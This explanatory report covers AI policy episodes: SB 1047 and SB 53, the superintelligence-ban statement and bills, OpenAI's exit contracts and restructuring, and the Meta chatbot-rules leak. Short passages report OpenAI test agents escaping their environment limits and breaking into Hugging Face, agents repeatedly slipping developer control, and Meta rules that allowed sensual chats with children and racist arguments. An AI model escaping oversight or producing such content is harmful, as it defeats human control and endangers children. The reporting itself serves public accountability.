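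A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a clearer test. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to plan against catastrophic harm, and let the state sue if they failed to do so and harm followed. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, although their executives had signed the extinction statement. Meta, whose leaders had not signed, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

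The critics were right that signing committed a company to little. OpenAI and Google endorsed the general warning, then fought SB 1047, the first serious American bill about the danger. But the bill is also the best evidence against the idea that extinction warnings were a way of avoiding regulation. The political arm of CAIS, the organisation that had published the statement, co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton campaigned for it. If the companies meant the statement as a distraction, it worked badly, because it gave their opponents an argument for the rules the companies then had to lobby against.

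### The call for a ban, 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is shorter than the institute's 2023 pause letter but makes a larger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could go ahead safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

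Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among more than 50,000 names and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI later gave conflicting totals, about 71,000 on one page and 134,000 on another. A poll released with the statement found that roughly two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

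Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the sentence about extinction, but they were not among the signatories at the launch. Signing this time would have meant opposing something their own companies were trying to do.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, objected that the statement gave no details of how a ban would work and that a ban would be very hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Two bills appeared the following year, one in London and one in Washington, which supports part of Alexander's reply.

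Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, though such bills rarely pass without government support. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and seek an international agreement. The government refused, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October to agree how far any rules on advanced AI should go. The Commons scheduled its first debate on regulating advanced AI, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, for November, according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

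Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also ban what the sponsors call precursors, such as systems able to deceive people or modify their own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it "faces long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

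Neither country had enacted a ban by early December 2026, so the statement had not changed the law in either. Its influence on the bills is plausible but hard to show. Sanders had spoken a week earlier at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that FLI runs. But the reason he gave reporters, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), was that the industry's own leaders acknowledged they were losing control. This also counts against the view that executives talk about catastrophe to keep legislators away.

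Events had also made the statement outdated. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. That September, a UN scientific panel cited the break-in when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

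By then FLI was asking for different things. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the leaders' words but wanted practical measures: licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems do serious harm, a halt to AI that improves itself, and exclusion from the market for companies that don't comply. Unlike the 2023 pause, most of these are measures a single government could impose on companies that want to do business in its territory.

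## OpenAI's exit contracts, 2024, and the whistleblower laws that followed

On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-head of a safety team at OpenAI, said the company was putting products ahead of safety. The same day, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those contract terms six days later but made no comparable concession to Leike. California passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers in September 2025, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

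### Ten days in May

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Leike announced on 14 May that they were leaving. They had jointly led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, but Leike made his resignation a warning, writing on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that OpenAI had disbanded the team, according to a story carried by NBC Los Angeles.

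Kelsey Piper explained in Vox why so few former OpenAI employees had spoken about the company. Their exit agreement banned them from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from admitting that the agreement existed.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

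On 22 May Vox published leaked company documents that made this hard to believe. Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed papers containing the threat to equity, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. In a message that Hasnain quotes from Vox, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read, so the signatures don't prove that Altman lied. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

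On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Quartz reported that OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, except those whom the company had also promised not to criticise. This freed "a majority" of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

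The leak was a direct cause of this governance change. Altman said OpenAI had already been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month, which would have helped people who left later. But on 18 May he only invited worried former employees to contact him. The general release came five days later, after the second Vox story.

### How the clause worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share of its future profits. The units vested over time, so employees gradually earned the right to keep them. The papers employees signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving to keep their vested units. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong ban on criticism.

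Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds units worth $2 million, of which $1.5 million has vested when she resigns. At most technology companies she would lose the unvested $500,000 and keep the rest, whatever she said afterwards. At OpenAI she could also lose the vested $1.5 million, five years' pay, if she refused to sign away her right to criticise the company, or if she signed and later gave a critical interview. If the units then tripled in value, speaking would cost her $4.5 million. The employees who had been there longest had the most to lose, and they probably also knew the most about the company.

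OpenAI also pressured departing employees in other ways. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee got legal advice and refused to sign, the company warned him that it could stop him from selling his units. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell only at events it organised, so the engineer might keep units worth $1.5 million on paper but never be able to sell them.

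Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign its exit contract, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They write that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

### What happened to Leike's complaint

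Altman replied to Leike that he was sad to see him go and that the company had more work to do. A day later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a joint statement that the company had raised awareness of AI's risks. Neither reply contained a new commitment.

Leike's complaint was partly about computing power, which safety researchers need for experiments on large models. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Fortune reported the same month, citing several unnamed people, that the team never received its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

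In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the 20% promise. Kwon answered that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. By then that team no longer existed, and Leike had gone to Anthropic. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps such a promise, because the company decides what counts as safety work.

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, eleven days after Leike's post. Altman was a member until September, when OpenAI said the committee could delay the release of a model. This was a governance change of some substance, but its link to Leike is unproven. OpenAI announced the committee alongside the news that it had begun training its next flagship model, and the board was still rebuilding after firing and rehiring Altman in November 2023.

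The two outcomes differed in large part because one required OpenAI to give up much less than the other. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's units, so releasing former staff meant giving up a threat but no money. Satisfying Leike would have meant diverting, for years, computing power that the company wanted for training and running its products.

Vox also had better evidence than Leike, who offered a judgement about priorities. Vox could show readers contracts with deadlines and signatures, and anyone could see whether OpenAI withdrew them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had also quit, said publicly on 22 May that she shared Leike's concerns and had others about accountability and transparency. But many of the people who could have supported Leike had signed the agreement Vox had just exposed.

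The contracts were a legal risk as well. Taking back pay that someone has already earned can lead to a lawsuit, and US securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting to the regulator. By contrast, no law required OpenAI to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The contracts also threatened almost everyone at the company, since any employee might leave one day, while the Superalignment team's budget mainly affected that team.

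### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use to them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what the signers feared was legal.

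They asked AI companies for four promises: to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who published confidential information after other routes had failed. OpenAI had largely met the first demand before the letter appeared. The last was much harder to accept because it would let employees decide when to publish company secrets. No AI company publicly accepted all four.

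Some OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. In a letter that the *Washington Post* reported on in July 2024, they said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers. The SEC seldom confirms or denies an investigation, so any effect the complaint had there is unproven. The complaint did reach Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades. He questioned Altman about the agreements that August and later wrote the federal bill.

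### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Vox story. Besides requiring the safety plans that OpenAI and Google opposed, the bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue regulations and set auditing standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It would also have protected whistleblowers, including contractors. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

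Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, although it had drawn plenty of attention. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

He then asked a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, for an alternative. As a Google scientist, Li had worried about how the press would treat Project Maven. The group's final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had already put whistleblower protections into a new bill, SB 53, and after the report he expanded it to follow the group's other recommendations.

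The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and amendments narrowed it further. Legislators removed the requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower section. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill.

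The exit contracts and the letter gave Wiener good arguments for protecting whistleblowers and may have helped that part of the bill survive, but their link to SB 53 is unproven. He was already working on AI safety before the leak, and the law's opening findings credit the expert group without mentioning OpenAI or the letter.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths caused by loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the act protects other employees only when they report a violation of the law.

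| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A violation of SB 53 or another law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Any other employee | No | Yes, under California's general whistleblower law |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | No | No |

A catastrophic danger is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A covered employee with "reasonable cause to believe" the danger exists may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct it.

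LawAI points out that nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. The law also applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, though the list has probably grown as models have become larger.

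An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the employee because motives are hard to prove. The state's own fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

SB 53 would have done little for Leike or Kokotajlo. It doesn't explicitly protect anyone who speaks to the public, even in an emergency. It also doesn't stop a company from making departing employees promise never to criticise it publicly, as long as the contract allows reports to officials and managers. OpenAI's voluntary promise of May 2024 therefore goes further than the law on the issue that caused the scandal, but OpenAI could withdraw it for future leavers.

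Many serious concerns also fall below SB 53's threshold, because a product can be bad for children without threatening a catastrophe as the law defines it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

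There is no public record yet of how often employees have used the law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about their reports every year, but the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that the late amendments had weakened the safeguards critics wanted. A low count in the attorney general's first report would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that few dangers exist or that few people feel safe reporting them.

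### The companies' own policies

SB 53 now requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. They must also give whoever made a report monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. However, LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

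Some companies promised whistleblower protections before the law required them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy provides an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit terms. The leak was at least part of the reason OpenAI published the policy.

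The exit-contract scandal also led people to ask on an online forum about the contracts of Anthropic, a competitor. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder responded by acknowledging that some of the company's severance agreements had restricted criticism too, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use such clauses in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The scandal probably contributed to these commitments too.

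### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, almost a year after the first Vox story. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the original sponsors. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

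Grassley's bill has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI had realised beforehand that a test might let AI agents break into Hugging Face, as happened in the summer of 2026. The engineer could have warned the government under Grassley's bill after reasonably concluding that the danger was substantial and specific. SB 53 would also have required the engineer either to have reason to expect a catastrophe or to have a violation of the law to report.

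The exit contracts helped prompt the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office said AI companies had allegedly used restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discouraged employees from going to the federal government. Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, which endorsed the bill, said it "answers the call" from AI employees for protection, according to Capitol Releases.

In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that had received it the day it was introduced, as Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows, even though 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment would also cover contractors.

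The bill remained stalled after the warnings of summer 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Even some supporters of whistleblower protection gave other measures higher priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that month to demand binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum, and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

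Neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment had become law by early December 2026. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats take over the majority in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

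## The 2025 letter asking attorneys general to block OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, more than 30 former OpenAI employees, academics and campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control over the business. Eighteen days later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October, both attorneys general let an amended restructuring go ahead after OpenAI made 20 concessions. But they had been investigating OpenAI long before they received the letter, so it is hard to tell how much the letter affected the outcome.

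### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donors gave $130.5 million, but training large models soon cost far more, so in 2019 the board set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

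The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had to accept that the mission came before profit. OpenAI also capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The caps would matter little unless OpenAI built AGI and became worth more than any company in history.

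In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise money. Many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and others had invested on condition that the structure change, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The company argued that if it couldn't raise enough, competitors with no charitable duty would overtake it.

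### The legal argument and the requests

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter, went to the attorneys general on 17 April and was published the following week. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract a year earlier. The Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed, as did several professors of corporate law. Most of the letter is about charity law, but NBC DFW quoted one former employee, Nisan Stiennon, as saying that OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed".

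The signers relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case that established that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. Any action of theirs that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it exceeds the charity's legal powers. OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. The signers argued that controlling a leading AI company served this purpose better than any sum of money could, so the board couldn't sell control even at a fair price. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

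The signers also answered OpenAI's worry about competitors by arguing that its success helps humanity only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. The best reason to think so, they argued, was the nonprofit's legal duty, which the plan would remove. This doesn't fully answer OpenAI's point, since a nonprofit can't do much with a laboratory that nobody will fund. But the signers also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why giving investors ordinary shares required ending the nonprofit's control. They were largely right, because OpenAI later gave investors ordinary shares while the nonprofit kept some control.

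The signers mainly asked the attorneys general to get answers to 13 questions about the restructuring plan, and to stop the plan and preserve six existing safeguards. They also proposed reforms to make the nonprofit's board more independent and better informed.

### Why the addressees mattered

Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, so a state's attorney general does it for them. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if incorporated elsewhere. State law makes him responsible for protecting their assets and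 ensuring that they follow their articles of incorporation.

Either attorney general could demand documents and ask a court to block the restructuring. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years, and half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on it going through. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to negotiate with anyone who could credibly threaten to sue.

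The signers had little leverage. Most of the former employees had left OpenAI at least a year earlier, so they couldn't threaten to quit as Google's staff had over Project Maven. The 2023 pause letter had far more signatures, but no one it addressed could have granted its request. The two attorneys general who received the 2025 letter could each do much of what the signers asked under existing law.

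Bonta and Jennings also had their own reason to listen. If the nonprofit gave up control, they would lose most of their authority over how OpenAI developed its technology, because their powers cover charities but not the ordinary business decisions of a PBC.

### What the signers won and lost

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the planned public benefit corporation (PBC). The organisers weren't satisfied. In a second letter a week later, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained that a controlling shareholder can usually elect a company's directors but can't run the company. The PBC's directors would still have to balance the mission against profit. Only large shareholders can sue a Delaware PBC for neglecting its mission, and the organisers knew of no reported case in which any had successfully enforced one. They asked for the PBC's founding certificate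 to include a duty to put the mission first, and for the nonprofit to have the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives, or some equally strong means of enforcement.

Bonta's office signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October, agreeing not to object to the restructuring. Jennings announced a day later that Delaware would not object either. The table compares the April requests with the final terms.

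| Request | Final terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 13 questions | Both offices investigated, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps, for example | Partly won |
| Stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control | The restructuring went ahead. The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, but other shareholders can also remove some | Partly won |
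| OpenAI's leaders owe their duty to the mission | The nonprofit's directors do. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security, but not on other matters | Partly won |
| Profit and winning the race come second to the mission | Only in decisions about safety and security | Partly won |
| Attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest can enforce the duty | The attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties and the agreed terms. The terms give outsiders no new right to sue | Partly won |
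| Keep the profit caps | OpenAI abolished them | Lost |
| Keep OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI, and help it instead | The PBC adopted the charter that contains the promise, but left it out of its founding certificate | Partly won |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has no such right | Lost |
| Remove directors who undermined the board's decision on the plan | No such term | Lost |
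| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who counts as independent | Partly won |
| The nonprofit's board has expertise, staff, money and information | The PBC must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. No term covers expertise | Mostly won |
| The attorneys general oversee the changes | OpenAI must meet California's office regularly, give 21 days' notice of major changes and pay for experts to review them | Won |

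The most valuable concession concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board created in 2024. It remains a committee of the nonprofit and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk rules would allow the release. Its chair can't sit on the PBC's board.

Whether this is a victory depends on what the result is compared with. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit lost a lot compared with the 2019 structure. A company that expects to bargain has a reason to start by asking for more than it needs, so the comparison with the December 2024 plan probably makes the result look better than it is.

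The money is even harder to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much the nonprofit gave up without knowing the caps. Under those caps, it might have received far more if OpenAI had built AGI. It instead received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, though press reports in January 2025 had suggested about $30 billion. By December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

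### Who changed OpenAI's mind

O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office also said that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Neither statement mentions the letter.

Both investigations also began well before the letter. Jennings opened hers on 9 October 2024. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), so his investigation must have started about a year before the letter.

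Others had campaigned too. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity, as the health insurer Blue Cross of California did when it became a for-profit company in the 1990s. On 9 April 2025, eight days before the letter, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. When OpenAI credited "civic leaders", it may have meant campaigners like these, or the nonprofits and advisers it had chosen to consult, rather than the letter's signers.

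Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, was suing it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI told Bonta that Musk was running a campaign of "harassment and misinformation" to help a competing company, and it had an obvious interest in not crediting Musk with anything. But the prospect of a takeover by Musk may also have influenced the plan. The second letter from Not for Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving its nonprofit special voting rights, which could help fend off a bid from him. So two months before the first letter, OpenAI already had its own reason to leave the nonprofit in control.

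The only evidence that the letter affected the May announcement is the timing. The evidence that it influenced the October terms is slightly better, though it was at most one of several causes. Under those terms, the PBC's founding certificate puts the mission first in safety decisions, and the nonprofit can remove the PBC's directors. The organisers had asked for versions of both in their second letter. But experienced charity lawyers could have thought of these terms themselves, and the two offices had other concerns. For example, the California agreement commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers, a subject that was not in the letter.

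### The terms in practice

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not for Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but pointed out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The organisers also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to give away its money. The committee's members are part-time directors who are supposed to oversee a company with thousands of employees.

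The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation (PBC) still have nearly the same members. When the attorneys general approved the deal, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest," LAist reported. The agreement gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who didn't also sit on the PBC's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That left nine of its 11 directors on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners.

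OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, exposing a failure in the area where the nonprofit had kept its authority. Agents had been getting around the limits of their test environment for weeks, and there is no public record of whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no charitable mission. The lawsuit therefore did not result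 from the letter, and it may never test the 2025 terms.

Musk's case didn't settle the central legal question either, which was whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The nonprofit could still lose control. It appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, and the California agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give those shares up. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and new investors may press for a simpler structure, as earlier ones did. The board would have to give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which is enough time for the state to go to court.

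## The leak of Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta had recently deleted those passages after a reporter asked about them. A senator opened an inquiry the next day, and about two weeks later Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December 2026. California had passed one, but its legislators were mostly responding to the death of a 14-year-old who had used another company's chatbot.

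### What the rules allowed

Meta offers an AI assistant on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, along with chatbots that play characters. A document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" contained the rules for all of them. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the Reuters story, which Global News ran in Canada as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

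Staff and contractors used the document to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly by having people judge sample replies. If the rules class a reply as acceptable, the person judging it approves it, and training does not discourage similar ones. The document said that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it described the limit of what a chatbot was allowed to do.

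Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to hold a romantic or sensual conversation with a child and comment on the child's attractiveness. In one approved reply, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent stories about living public figures as long as they added a disclaimer that the stories were untrue.

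Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Several examples and a cut-off at age 13 are harder to explain as a mistake than a single bad line in 200 pages would be, because somebody must have thought about them. Stone also said that Meta's policies prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

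### Why a reporter's question worked

Reuters sent Meta its questions in early August, and Meta removed the passages on flirting and romance with children before the story ran. Meta said it had acted after receiving the questions, so the removal was a direct effect of the leak.

Meta's own staff had raised similar concerns much earlier. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published a story by Jeff Horwitz, who later wrote the Reuters one. It described sexual role-play between Meta's chatbots and test users who said they were minors. A month later, attorney general's offices in 28 states quoted the story in a letter to Meta, sent by the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025). By this account, employees had warned that looser limits would let children find chatbots that would take part in sexual fantasies. One employee wrote, "We should not be testing these capabilities on youth".

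Those employees were arguing against the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had reportedly scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Employees who objected internally were asking Meta to make a product less engaging because of a harm that might never become public, and managers could put off the decision indefinitely.

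Reuters gave Meta a deadline and asked about particular sentences in the rules. Executives had to decide within days whether to defend, in print, a compliment about an eight-year-old's body, rather than weigh child safety against engagement in general. Deleting the passages was also easy, because Meta could do it without withdrawing a product or losing a customer.

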